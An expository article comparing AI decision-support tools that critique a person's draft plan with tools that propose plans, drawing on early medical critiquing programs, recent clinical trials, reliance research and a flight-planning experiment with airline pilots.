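# AI that critiques a person's plan compared with AI that proposes one

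## What it means to critique a plan or to propose one

Decision support software helps a person choose what to do. It can either critique a plan the person has already made or propose one for the person to accept or reject. The distinction goes back to medical programs of the 1980s, long before language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose).

A hospital doctor might admit a patient with an abdominal infection and, worried about resistant bacteria, order cefepime, a broad-spectrum antibiotic. In a critiquing design, the program runs only after the doctor has entered that order. It checks the order against the patient's record and reports that the risk of a resistant infection looks low. In a proposing design, the doctor enters symptoms and test results, and the program displays a diagnosis and a drug before the doctor has ordered anything. The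 doctor signs the prescription in both designs, but in the second the plan to be checked is the program's rather than the doctor's.

A plan is any decision or piece of work that someone has drafted but can still change, such as a diagnosis, a prescription, a route or a review. In a critiquing design, the person drafts the plan first and the AI comments on it. In a proposing design, the AI puts forward its own plan or answer and the person accepts, changes or rejects it. A program that comments on a plan is called a critic. It can fail by missing an error or by raising a false alarm about something sound.

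Clinics already use tools similar to both versions of the story. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) describes an American tool that critiques doctors' antibiotic orders. It responds only when a doctor orders a broad-spectrum antibiotic for an adult outside intensive care. A statistical model then estimates the chance that a resistant organism is causing the infection. If that chance is below 10%, a prompt recommends a standard drug, and the doctor can override it for any reason. Among 36,861 patients with cancer in four randomized trials, the prompts, together with teaching and feedback for doctors, cut early broad-spectrum treatment by 17% to 27%, with no evidence of longer stays or more transfers to intensive care.

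Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, tested ePOCT+, a tool that proposes plans, in 32 Rwandan health centres. Nurses entered their findings on a tablet as they examined sick children. The algorithm guided the examination and tests, then proposed diagnoses and treatments that the nurse could accept or override. When nurses completed the tool, they prescribed antibiotics in 24.5% of consultations, compared with 70.5% under routine care. The Rwandan trial was not randomized. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* reports a randomized trial of the same tool with 44,306 children in Tanzania, which found a nearly threefold reduction in antibiotic prescribing and no rise in treatment failure.

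The larger fall does not show that proposing works better than critiquing. Each team compared its tool with ordinary care, the patients were very different, and ePOCT+ came with blood tests that the Rwandan clinics did not otherwise offer to children.

### Four features to keep apart

*Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a survey for Canada's defence research agency, distinguishes the two designs by their inputs. An expert system, the older name for a program that solves problems from stored specialist knowledge, takes in a problem and returns a solution. A critiquing system also takes in the user's solution, and returns comments on it. Real tools also differ in ways this definition leaves open. The features that matter are who drafts first, what the AI returns, whether its output appears unasked, and whether the person must respond. An experiment that changes several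 of these at once cannot show which one affected the result.

Researchers call the two possible orders of drafting human-first and AI-first. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), in earlier experiments people who saw the AI's recommendation first decided faster and felt more confident, while people who had to make a provisional decision first relied less on wrong recommendations. In the usual human-first experiment, however, the AI does not critique the person's draft. It shows the same answer it would have shown without the draft, and the person compares the two.

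The system can return a flag alone, a flag with a reason, a suggested alternative or a complete answer. A flag can be easy to produce. Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, point out that a spelling checker is useful although it could never write the memo, and Irandoust cites a kitchen-design critic with only 24 rules that helped both amateurs and professionals. Commenting on a whole plan is harder. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, observes that a full critic is typically harder to build than a program that solves the problem its own way, because users may take many different approaches and the critic must be able to produce sensible comments on each.

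Critics also differ in timing. Irandoust calls a critic active if it monitors the work continuously and passive if it waits for a request. Neither is clearly better. In one study that Irandoust describes, designers called on a passive critic only after repairs already took a lot of work, but professional designers working with active critics found that interruptions could break their concentration. A program that proposes a plan can likewise show it at once or wait until the user presses a button.

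Critiques also differ in how much they require the person to respond. A writer can ignore an underlined word indefinitely, while a box that blocks a doctor's order until the doctor clicks or types a reason gets attention even when the alarm is false. Some tools vary the demand. AI Consult, a language model that checks clinicians' work in Kenya, for example, grades its alerts green, yellow or red.

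These features explain why so many systems are hard to classify. *Critiquing* (Gertner, 1996) opens with a scene in which a junior surgeon plans a CT scan for a patient bleeding from a gunshot wound. The senior doctor interrupts to say that an abdominal X-ray would give the same information faster, and that a chest X-ray would show whether the bullet had travelled upward. This is a critique, because it responds to a plan the junior surgeon had already formed. It is also partly a proposal, because the junior surgeon must now accept or reject someone else's plan under time pressure, much as the user of a system that proposes plans would. The American antibiotic prompt is also mixed, because it appears only after an order and then recommends an alternative.

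A critic that only displays flags may still have computed a plan of its own. Irandoust distinguishes analytical critics, which test the user's plan against rules, from differential critics, which compute their own solution and report where the user's plan departs from it. An analytical critic for kitchens can flag the position of the stove without computing an ideal kitchen. A differential critic may flag parts of a good plan only because they differ from its own solution, and a user who follows every flag ends up with the program's plan.

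### Who checks whom

When an AI proposes a plan, the person checks the AI's work, but when it critiques a plan, the person remains the author and the AI does the checking. Choosing between the two designs is therefore a decision about oversight as well as accuracy.

Checking a machine's answer is awkward. Irandoust reports an old objection that users of advice-giving systems must overrule, when appropriate, a machine "whose competence is presumed to exceed" their own. A person who has not worked through the case also has little to check the answer against. Someone who wrote the plan has at least thought about the problem and can compare the machine's comments with their own reasons for the plan.

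Whether an AI critiques a plan or proposes one can affect what is usually called human agency, meaning how far the person forms the plan, understands the reasons for it and can decide otherwise. A tool can preserve one of these without preserving the others. If it proposes a plan and explains it well, a doctor may understand the plan without having formed it. If it critiques the doctor's plan but blocks every order it objects to, the doctor still drafts the plan but loses much of the freedom to decide otherwise.

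Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that people who regularly use a model's work in place of their own may also, over time, lose the skills they need to judge that work. They concede that losing a narrow skill to a very reliable tool, as with calculators and mental arithmetic, may matter little. So the argument for having people write their own plans is strongest where the AI still makes errors that only a practised person would notice. It weakens as the AI improves, if someone can verify the improvement.

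Silverman and Wenig recommend critics for users who can already generate their own solutions, so an AI that proposes a plan may better suit users who can't. Kulinkina and colleagues note that clinicians treating children in sub-Saharan Africa perform, on average, only half of the recommended assessments. A critic that responded only to the prescription would be reviewing a plan made without the missing findings. ePOCT+ guides the examination from the start, so it could prompt clinicians to make those assessments before they choose a treatment.

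### Reliance, and how researchers measure it

Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is ignoring it when it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish these behaviours from trust, which is an attitude. A person in a hurry, for example, may follow a system without trusting it much. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Anchoring is being pulled towards the first answer seen, whatever its source. People who draft a plan before seeing the AI's answer avoid anchoring on that answer, but they can anchor on their own draft and dismiss a good objection. Language models can anchor too, as one did in a diagnosis trial when it saw the doctor's answer first.

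Final answers alone reveal little about reliance. Someone who ends up agreeing with a wrong recommendation may have held the same wrong view beforehand. The standard experiment therefore asks for an answer, shows the advice, asks again, and then splits the cases by whether the advice was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such studies and set out the possible patterns. The informative ones are those in which the person and the AI start out on opposite sides of the truth:

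| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person switched to good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

This table gives two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people kept when the advice was wrong. These rates can move in opposite directions, which a single accuracy figure would hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people better at taking good advice than explanations based on features of the case did, but worse at resisting bad advice than they were with no explanation.

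Giving reasons for advice does not automatically help people tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, reports an experiment on advice that combines several kinds of data. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations did raise appropriate reliance overall, by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but there was no sign that they helped people distinguish good advice from bad.

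*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues against judging reliance one case at a time, because it is sensible to follow an adviser who is nearly always right, even though this sometimes means following a wrong answer. The paper defines reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and compares that probability with what an ideally rational decision-maker would do given the same information. Losses can then arise because people follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or because they follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. These problems need different remedies. Publishing the AI's accuracy might improve the overall rate but do nothing for someone who cannot spot the bad answers.

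These measurements require a first answer, so experimenters must have people draft one before they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis did so. Much of what researchers know about reliance on AI proposals therefore comes from people who already had a plan of their own, while a doctor using a tool that proposes plans may not have one. The participants were also mostly laypeople, in 20 of the 22 studies.

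The measures fit critics less well because a critic's silence also conveys information. A doctor who takes the absence of a flag as approval and skips a check shows automation bias, even though there was no advice to accept or reject. A fair test of a critic has to count the errors it did not flag.

### An invented example

The following figures are invented to show how the AI's accuracy and the person's behaviour combine.

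Suppose people working alone produce faulty plans 20% of the time. An AI critic flags 70% of the faulty plans and 10% of the sound ones. People correct the plan after 60% of the true flags and spoil it after 20% of the false ones. They therefore correct 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of the faulty plans, leaving 58% faulty, and spoil 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of the sound ones. The final share of faulty plans is 0.20 × 0.58 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 13.2%.

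Suppose the same people instead use an AI that proposes plans, and 10% of its proposals are wrong. They follow 50% of the wrong proposals and 85% of the right ones, and otherwise use their own plan, which is still wrong 20% of the time. The probability that they end up with a wrong plan is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.60 when the proposal is wrong and 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 when it is right. Their final error rate is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 8.7%.

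| Arrangement | Final error |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 20.0% |
| Person with critic | 13.2% |
| Person with proposer that is wrong 10% of the time | 8.7% |
| Person with proposer that is wrong 25% of the time | 17.3% |

If a proposer is wrong in a share *w* of cases, final error is 0.03 + 0.57*w*. This equals the critic's 13.2% when *w* is close to 18%, so the proposing design does better than the critiquing design only when *w* is lower than that. When *w* is about 30%, people do no better with the proposer than working alone. If people followed 60% of wrong answers, roughly the rate in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the break-even point would drop to about 16%.

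Which answers people follow matters as much as how many they follow. With the better proposer, people in the example follow 81.5% of all answers. If they followed the same share but chose them at random, final error would be 11.9% instead of 8.7%, which is worse than if they accepted every answer. Guo and colleagues separate this kind of loss from the loss caused by following too many or too few answers.

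The calculation makes some generous assumptions. It holds the critic's quality fixed while the proposer gets worse, but if both run on the same model, a weak proposer probably comes with a weak critic. If the critic flags only 50% of faulty plans and 20% of sound ones, the final error with the critic is 17.2%, the same as with the proposer that is wrong a quarter of the time.

It also assumes that errors are independent, meaning people are no more likely than usual to be wrong when the proposer is wrong. But cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. Suppose people working alone still err in 20% of plans overall, but in half of the cases where the weaker proposer is wrong. Final error then rises from 17.3% to 19.9%, barely better than people working alone. A critic can also miss the same mistakes people miss. If it catches only 40% of the mistakes people really make, final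 error with the critic is 16.8%, even if it did well on a test set of planted errors.

People may also draft less carefully once they know that a critic will check their work. If they err in 25% of drafts as a result, final error is 16.0%. If they err in 32%, the critic only offsets the carelessness it caused. When the AI proposes the plan, the figure for the fallback is doubtful, because someone who saw the AI's answer first may have no independent plan to return to.

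Finally, how often people act on flags depends on what the critic displays. Suppose it suggests an alternative with every flag, and people treat these suggestions as they treat a proposer's answers, acting on 85% of the true flags and 50% of the false ones. They repair many more faulty plans, but they also spoil 4.0% of all plans, up from 1.6%. The final error rate falls only from 13.2% to 12.1%.

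## ATTENDING and the medical critiquing programs that followed

Before an operation, an anaesthetist plans which drugs to give and how to keep the patient breathing. In the early 1980s, Perry Miller, an anaesthetist at Yale, wrote a program called ATTENDING to comment on that plan while the anaesthetist could still change it. According to Gertner, it was the first program to be called a critiquing system.

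Rennels and Miller (1988), in *Artificial intelligence research in anesthesia and intensive care*, describe an earlier program by Harrison and Johnson that used about a thousand rules to turn the details of a case into recommendations. Most of the rules tied one fact about the patient to one piece of advice, such as "avoid vasopressors" (drugs that raise blood pressure). Some of the advice could be contradictory, and the anaesthetist had to sort that out. ATTENDING started from the anaesthetist's own plan instead, so its advice concerned a set of choices that the anaesthetist had already tried to fit together.

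### How ATTENDING produced a critique

The anaesthetist used menus to describe the patient, the operation and the plan. The plan had four parts: medication beforehand, induction (making the patient unconscious), intubation (placing a breathing tube) and maintenance (keeping the patient unconscious).

ATTENDING held the possible plans in what Miller (1983) calls an augmented decision network, which resembles a set of route maps. Each arrow stands for an action, such as giving ketamine, and some arrows expand into a further map of smaller decisions. General anaesthesia, for example, expands into choices about intubation, induction and maintenance. A complete route through the maps is a complete plan. Rennels and Miller trace one route for general anaesthesia, with rapid intubation using the muscle relaxant succinylcholine, induction with thiopental, and maintenance with nitrous oxide, curare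 and enflurane. The program could look for alternatives by taking a different arrow at any point on the anaesthetist's route.

Each arrow also listed the risks that its action posed for different patients. ATTENDING first made a rough comparison of the risks of the anaesthetist's route and those of other routes, then refined it with rules for particular circumstances. Miller calls this method heuristic, meaning that it relied on rules of thumb. Finally, the program passed the plan, and any alternatives worth discussing, to a component that assembled English paragraphs from stored sentence fragments. The program also confirmed acceptable choices.

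Rennels and Miller give the example of a man with severe asthma who needs an operation and may have low blood volume. The anaesthetist proposes induction with thiopental. ATTENDING's critique includes the risks that the asthma could lead to airway spasm and the low blood volume to a fall in blood pressure. It offers ketamine as an alternative because ketamine supports blood pressure and widens the airways. The anaesthetist makes the final choice.

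This comment is partly a proposal, like the antibiotic prompt that recommends a standard drug. It is also rather one-sided, because the paragraph lists two risks of thiopental and two advantages of ketamine but no risk of ketamine. An anaesthetist who knew ketamine well could take its risks into account, but a trainee might simply switch drugs, and the critique would then have worked much like a recommendation.

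Miller's group later wrote critiquing programs for other fields. VQ-ATTENDING, which critiqued ventilator settings, first inferred the goals of treatment and then judged the plan against them. In one example, a patient with raised pressure inside the skull has dangerously low blood oxygen. The doctor proposes to keep the oxygen supply at 60% and slightly raise the air pressure that the ventilator maintains in the lungs. VQ-ATTENDING treats adequate oxygen as the urgent goal, but suggests trying pure oxygen first because higher pressure in the lungs may worsen the pressure in the skull. Rennels and Miller ask what such a program should do if the doctor's goals differ from the ones it inferred. They suggest that it could critique the goals as well, but the prototype did not resolve the question.

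### Variation in practice

Miller had three main reasons for critiquing plans instead of telling doctors what to do: good doctors treat the same patient differently, doctors might accept a critic more readily, and a critic might raise fewer legal problems.

Gertner attributes Miller's interest in critiquing largely to variation in medical practice. Anaesthetists differ in training and experience, and they notice things about a patient that are hard to put into a rule. A program that proposes a single plan will often contradict a doctor who has done nothing wrong, whereas a critiquing program can accept any of several sound plans and flag only avoidable risks.

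But a critiquing program still needs a standard to judge plans against, and somebody has to choose it. *Optimizing Radiologic Workup* (Swett, Rothschild and colleagues, 1989), which Miller co-wrote, describes DxCON, a program that critiqued the order in which doctors requested scans for suspected blockage of the bile ducts. In one case, a doctor had started with a CT scan, which was unremarkable, and then ordered an ultrasound. DxCON criticized both decisions, on the grounds that ultrasound should normally come first because it is cheap, portable and sensitive, and that there was no reason to do one after a satisfactory CT scan.

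Swett and colleagues accept that DxCON takes a particular point of view, and argue that it would be of limited use if it didn't. They acknowledge that this is a problem when experts disagree, and they had built an experimental system that could present more than one school of thought. A critiquing program therefore accepts legitimate variation only where its designers have recognised it as legitimate, and it can object to a good plan of a kind they never considered.

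Miller's argument would be stronger if doctors who favour different treatments could still agree on which criticisms are fair. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* (2024) provides some evidence that doctors can agree about criticisms. It reports a test of DiscovErr, a program that critiques the treatment of diabetes. Two specialists assessed 172 of the program's comments and fully or partly agreed with each other about the correctness of 171. The researchers did not measure whether the two would have chosen the same treatments. The specialists were also judging comments they had been shown, and people may accept a plausible comment that they would never have made themselves.

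### Legal responsibility

Miller (1983) claims in *Medical Plan-Analysis* that critiquing has medicolegal advantages over programs that in effect tell a physician how to practise medicine. The reasoning, according to Swett and colleagues, is that a critic, like a medical textbook, gives explanations that the doctor uses to make an informed decision, and the computer takes no direct action.

This does not separate the two designs very well, because a program that proposes a treatment and explains it also leaves the decision to the doctor. A critiquing program does leave clearer evidence that the doctor formed a plan independently, which could help the doctor. But the record could also hurt a doctor who dismissed a written objection before a patient came to harm.

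Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, ran a randomised experiment to test whether doctors check a computer's advice more carefully when they alone are responsible for the result. They assigned 105 licensed physicians, recruited through a Chinese online platform, to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group.

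Every physician worked through ten written cases, five easy and five difficult. For each, they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model. If the two diagnoses differed, they could revise their own. The groups differed only in what the screen told them about responsibility. One group read that the physician was fully responsible, and another that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. In a third group, which Liu and Wu call dynamic, cues about accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group saw no message about responsibility.

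| Responsibility condition | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic: cues at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic group did better than the control group by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 4.3 to 20.7). The lower accuracy under equal responsibility could be due to chance (P = .07), but the physicians in that group were clearly worse at judging how much to trust their own answers.

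First diagnoses did not differ significantly between the groups, so the differences arose after the physicians saw the AI's answer. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the others did. These two groups did not differ significantly in how often they changed their diagnoses, but their final accuracy was 22 points apart, so much of that gap must come from which diagnoses they changed. Liu and Wu suggest that people who share responsibility may leave some of the thinking to the AI, but they did not measure this.

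The result under full responsibility matters most for Miller's argument. Physicians who read that they alone were responsible did no better than the control group. The groups were so small that the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 10. Even so, the experiment does not support the idea that leaving doctors with all the responsibility is itself a safeguard. The dynamic result is more encouraging for critiquing programs, which likewise step in when their assessment differs from the doctor's. Liu and Wu warn that alert fatigue could weaken the effect over time.

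This experiment conveyed responsibility only through text on a screen, and no patient could be harmed. It also didn't compare critiquing with proposing, because physicians in all four groups diagnosed first and then saw a complete answer from the AI.

### Acceptance, and the hidden plan in ONCOCIN

Doctors in the 1980s tended to reject computer systems that they found slow or intrusive, or that seemed to challenge their judgement. Miller predicted that they might accept a critic more readily, writing that the approach "may prove more acceptable clinically". The nearest thing to a test of this prediction came from ONCOCIN, a program developed at Stanford to advise doctors on cancer treatment.

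ONCOCIN based its advice on protocols, the written treatment schedules that cancer doctors follow. It originally proposed the treatment, and doctors had to justify any change. Gertner reports that users had significant difficulty with having to justify every override. Langlotz and Shortliffe described a critiquing version in 1983.

The new version of the program still worked out a complete treatment but did not show it immediately. It asked for the doctor's plan and arranged it as a hierarchy, with larger decisions divided into smaller ones. It then compared the two plans step by step, listed the significant differences and asked whether the doctor wanted an explanation. If so, it displayed an English translation of the rule behind its own choice. The doctor could then ask about any of the facts supporting that rule. Gertner found this procedure awkward and slow, which was acceptable in a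 consultation before treatment but not in an emergency.

ONCOCIN supports the argument from acceptance less strongly than it first appears to. Its users had complained about having to justify their overrides, and the developers could have fixed that by no longer asking for reasons while still having the program propose treatments. Because they changed who drafted the plan first and the override procedure at the same time, the episode can't show which change doctors would have welcomed.

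The critiquing version of ONCOCIN shows how similar the two designs can be. It generated its own treatment plan, as a proposing program would, but compared that plan with the doctor's instead of displaying it. An error in the hidden plan could therefore produce a false alarm against a sound treatment. If the doctor and the program made the same mistake, the comparison would miss it. Choosing to critique also saved the developers no work, since they needed both the whole treatment program and a way to compare plans.

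Whether a critiquing program needs a complete plan of its own depends largely on whether the decisions in its field can be judged separately, a feature Miller identified while building critics for different branches of medicine. In anaesthesia, Gertner explains, the method of intubation has little to do with the drug that starts the anaesthesia, so a critic can judge them one at a time. The right treatment for a stab wound, however, depends on the patient's other wounds and the team's other goals. Gertner adds that a set of rules is enough where decisions are mostly a matter of taste, as in kitchen design. In trauma care, some plans are much better than others, so a critic needs to know roughly what the best one would be.

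Many critics therefore work from partial knowledge. Silverman and Wenig describe programs that solve only selected parts of the problem, compare their solutions with the user's work and decide whether a difference justifies interrupting the user. A critic of prescriptions may need no solution at all. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* (2010) describes critics made of rules that link a set of conditions directly to a criticism. HyperCritic, which reviewed general practitioners' records of patients with high blood pressure, checked for conditions that made a newly started drug unsafe. A critic that relies on such rules will miss any error its designers did not anticipate, whereas a critic with a full plan can at least detect that the user's plan differs from its own.

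### TraumaTIQ

Gertner developed the hidden plan further in TraumaTIQ, a critic for doctors treating gunshot and stab wounds to the chest and abdomen. TraumaTIQ was added to TraumAID, a University of Pennsylvania program that recommended a plan of tests and treatment and revised it as new information came in. Gertner saw two weaknesses in TraumAID. Doctors had no need to read its recommendations while treatment was going well, and if they chose a different course, TraumAID could not critique it.

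ATTENDING could ask for a full plan because its users had time to enter one before the operation. A trauma team is busy with the patient and may carry out parts of a plan almost as soon as it forms them. TraumaTIQ therefore worked from the team's orders. It used the facts of the case to infer which goals each order was meant to serve, and updated the inferred plan with each new order. It then compared this plan with TraumAID's and looked for necessary actions that were missing, actions that were unjustified, and actions that were out of sequence. A filter removed the less important discrepancies, and the program described the rest in short sentences. The method depended on the interval between ordering a procedure and doing it, when the team could still cancel.

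A program that infers a user's goals can get them wrong. If it infers the wrong purpose for a scan, for example, it may object to a sensible order. ATTENDING avoided this kind of mistake by having users state their goals.

An earlier study gave good reason to think the hidden plan was worth consulting. Expert judges compared TraumAID's plans with the care that 97 patients had actually received. They rated the actual care unacceptable in 14 cases and TraumAID's plan unacceptable in 4. The doctors' common faults were unjustified risky tests, omitted treatment and delays in urgent steps. TraumAID's plans had an advantage in this comparison because they were never carried out.

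Gertner, Webber and colleagues (1997), in *On-line assurance in the initial definitive management of multiple trauma*, reused the judges' comments from that study to evaluate TraumaTIQ. The program critiqued the 97 plans that doctors had actually followed, and the researchers checked how many of the three judges' criticisms it also made. Gertner reports that TraumaTIQ produced 48.3% of the comments made by only one judge and 70.3% of those made by two or more, a statistically significant relationship. Its evaluations of the plans also helped predict the judges' overall ratings of the cases.

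TraumaTIQ thus matched the experts best where they agreed with one another. This is desirable because a comment from a single judge may reflect personal preference, though it may also be something the other two overlooked. But the program still missed about 30% of the criticisms that at least two experts shared. The two percentages also don't account for false alarms, so a useless program that objected to every action and omission would have matched all of the judges' comments.

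The test of DiscovErr partly fills that gap, because it started from the program's comments instead of the experts'. Both specialists considered 89% of the comments important, and one considered a further 8% important. The more serious gap in the TraumaTIQ study is that the program reviewed cases after the fact, so the doctors who treated the patients never saw its comments. The study therefore can't show whether they would have noticed a comment in time, believed it or changed an order because of it. It also didn't compare TraumaTIQ's critiques with showing the doctors TraumAID's plan, which the judges had found acceptable in nearly every case.

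### Why few of the programs reached routine use

None of the programs that Rennels and Miller surveyed in 1988, including ATTENDING and VQ-ATTENDING, was in clinical operation. Many were not yet meant to be. Their developers wrote them to find out what giving medical advice by computer would involve, and counted a partial solution as a success if it exposed the difficulties. Miller used ATTENDING experimentally to teach trainee anaesthetists. A grant record from NIH (1988), the American medical research agency, describes plans to test HT-ATTENDING, a program that critiques drug treatment for high blood pressure, in a controlled experiment at a Yale clinic, followed by a period of clinical use.

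The critiquing design was probably not the main obstacle to clinical use, because programs that gave advice directly were not in use either. One of them, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, helped doctors adjust doses of a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In a review of 19 patients' records, it detected all four cases of poisoning before the doctors had and raised no false alarms about the other 15 patients. Yet it was not in clinical use in 1988. The program ignored many other illnesses that a heart patient might have. Rennels and Miller list handling the full range of patients as a major unsolved problem, along with faulty monitor readings and differences in practice between hospitals.

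Some of the difficulties were worse for critiquing programs. Doctors had to enter a good deal of clinical information to use any of these systems, and for ATTENDING or DxCON they also had to enter their plan. The programs' knowledge needed updating, particularly in a field like blood pressure treatment, where it was changing fast. Doctors also had to decide to consult the program. Swett and colleagues point out that this makes the program worthless to a doctor who wrongly believes the right test is obvious, which is the kind of doctor a critic ought to help.

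They proposed fixing this by building the critic into the hospital's computer system, where it could check orders as doctors placed them and comment only on the doubtful ones. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* cites later evidence that such critics affect practice more than systems that doctors must choose to consult. This may be as much because the comments arrive unasked as because they are critiques.

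Intensive care staff already had some experience with unsolicited comments. Rennels and Miller describe a "smart" alarm for breathing machines that researchers in San Francisco tried on 157 heart surgery patients over six months. It went off 476 times, about 80 times a month. The researchers interviewed the nurses and found that the kinds of alarm they considered most useful occurred fewer than six times a month. The nurses saw the system as a useful backup on those rare occasions.

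## Airline pilots given computer-proposed routes

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested how seeing a computer-generated route changes what airline pilots examine before they choose a route. Unlike the TraumaTIQ study, their experiment showed people the computer's plan before they decided.

Airliners rarely follow their original flight plan exactly. Storms move, traffic builds up or a passenger falls ill, and the crew has to change the route in consultation with air traffic controllers and the airline's dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground. The new route must be safe, and it should save fuel and time and avoid turbulence. Many routes are possible because each is a chain of legs between fixed navigation points, and a pilot can often go several ways from each point.

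Layton and colleagues built a program called the Flight-Planning Test Bed. One screen showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route and the weather, either current or forecast for an hour later. A second screen showed the altitude and turbulence for each leg, and the arrival time and remaining fuel for up to four routes.

### Three versions of the program

The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions. In the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the program calculated the best altitudes, the fuel and the arrival time. The constraints version added a tool that let pilots set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and also displayed a new route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. By default, this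 route avoided all forecast turbulence and rain. The instructions told pilots that they could accept it, keep the original route or develop their own.

The automatic version is a proposing design. The sketching version shares one feature with a critiquing design, since the pilot drafted a route first and the computer responded, but the computer only calculated consequences, such as how much fuel the route would use. It did not object to a route or warn that the route ran close to a storm. The experiment therefore compares a proposing design with drafting by hand with the help of those calculations, and it can't show how pilots would have done with a full critic.

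The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. After about an hour and a half of training, they worked through four cases while thinking aloud.

### Three cases in which the computer's route was sound

In Case 1, a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, met a line of thunderstorms. All 30 pilots went north of it. Nine of the ten pilots in both the constraints group and the automatic group took the computer's route, compared with two of the ten who could only sketch. Six of the other eight sketchers kept farther from the storm.

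Four of the sketchers explored more than one class of route in detail, meaning that they drew routes both north and south of the storm. None of the other 20 pilots did. This measure leaves out alternatives that pilots considered but didn't draw. For instance, one pilot in the automatic group talked about the tailwinds to the south but drew no route there.

The narrower search did no harm in this case. Layton and colleagues considered both the computer's route and the more cautious routes reasonable, and two of the pilots who sketched routes wasted some fuel by leaving the original route too late.

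Case 2 shows more clearly how leaving the drafting to people can lead to worse routes. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, the southern part of the storm looked smaller, which made a southern route tempting, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. All ten pilots in the automatic group and nine in the constraints group went north. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, using about 3% more fuel and taking about 8 minutes longer.

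Eight of the ten sketchers had considered alternatives, drawing routes on both sides of the storm. But three of the ten had not looked at the wind map, so they didn't realise that they would face headwinds. A critic that pointed out the headwinds might have prevented this mistake without proposing a route.

In Case 4, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans faced a single storm near Dallas. The northern route was the shortest, but the storm was drifting north-east, so this route broke a rule of thumb that pilots should pass upwind of a thunderstorm. The southern route needed about 2% more fuel and 3 more minutes. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route. Seven pilots in the automatic group chose the northern route, which the computer had suggested, compared with five in each of the other groups. This difference could easily be due to chance.

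Some pilots thought the extra margin of safety was worth 3 minutes and others didn't, and Layton and colleagues counted neither choice as an error. Miller saw the same kind of legitimate variation among anaesthetists.

### A route between two storms

The researchers chose Case 3 because the computer's suggestion was poor. On the flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, thunderstorms were scattered over a large area. Some reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. The automatic version suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. The forecast map showed a clear gap there, and the program treated the forecast as certain. But summer thunderstorms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two could have grown and merged. If a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and rain, the program suggested a western route that the researchers considered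 much better.

Of the ten pilots in each group, four in the automatic group, three in the constraints group and one in the sketching group chose the eastern route. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an earlier report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". That is strong wording for a difference of three pilots. A gap at least this large between the automatic and sketching groups would arise by chance about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided).

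The order of the cases may also have contributed. All the pilots worked through the same cases in the same order, so those in the automatic group had seen two good suggestions before the bad one and had some reason to trust the program. The experiment can't separate the effect of that experience from the effect of the display.

The pilots' spoken comments, which are more informative than the counts, show that those who took the bad route did not accept the route on the screen without question. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group drew more than one class of route in this case, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the constraints group, so at least three of the four who accepted the eastern route must have drawn an alternative first.

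One pilot in the automatic group began by comparing the computer's route with the original. He then sketched a western route but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence over its last third. He took the computer's route, although he said afterwards that he would prefer the western one. Several others in the group reasoned the same way. They ruled out the west because of a single fault, noticed no other plausible route, and fell back on the computer's. They did not test the computer's eastern route in a comparable way by asking what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

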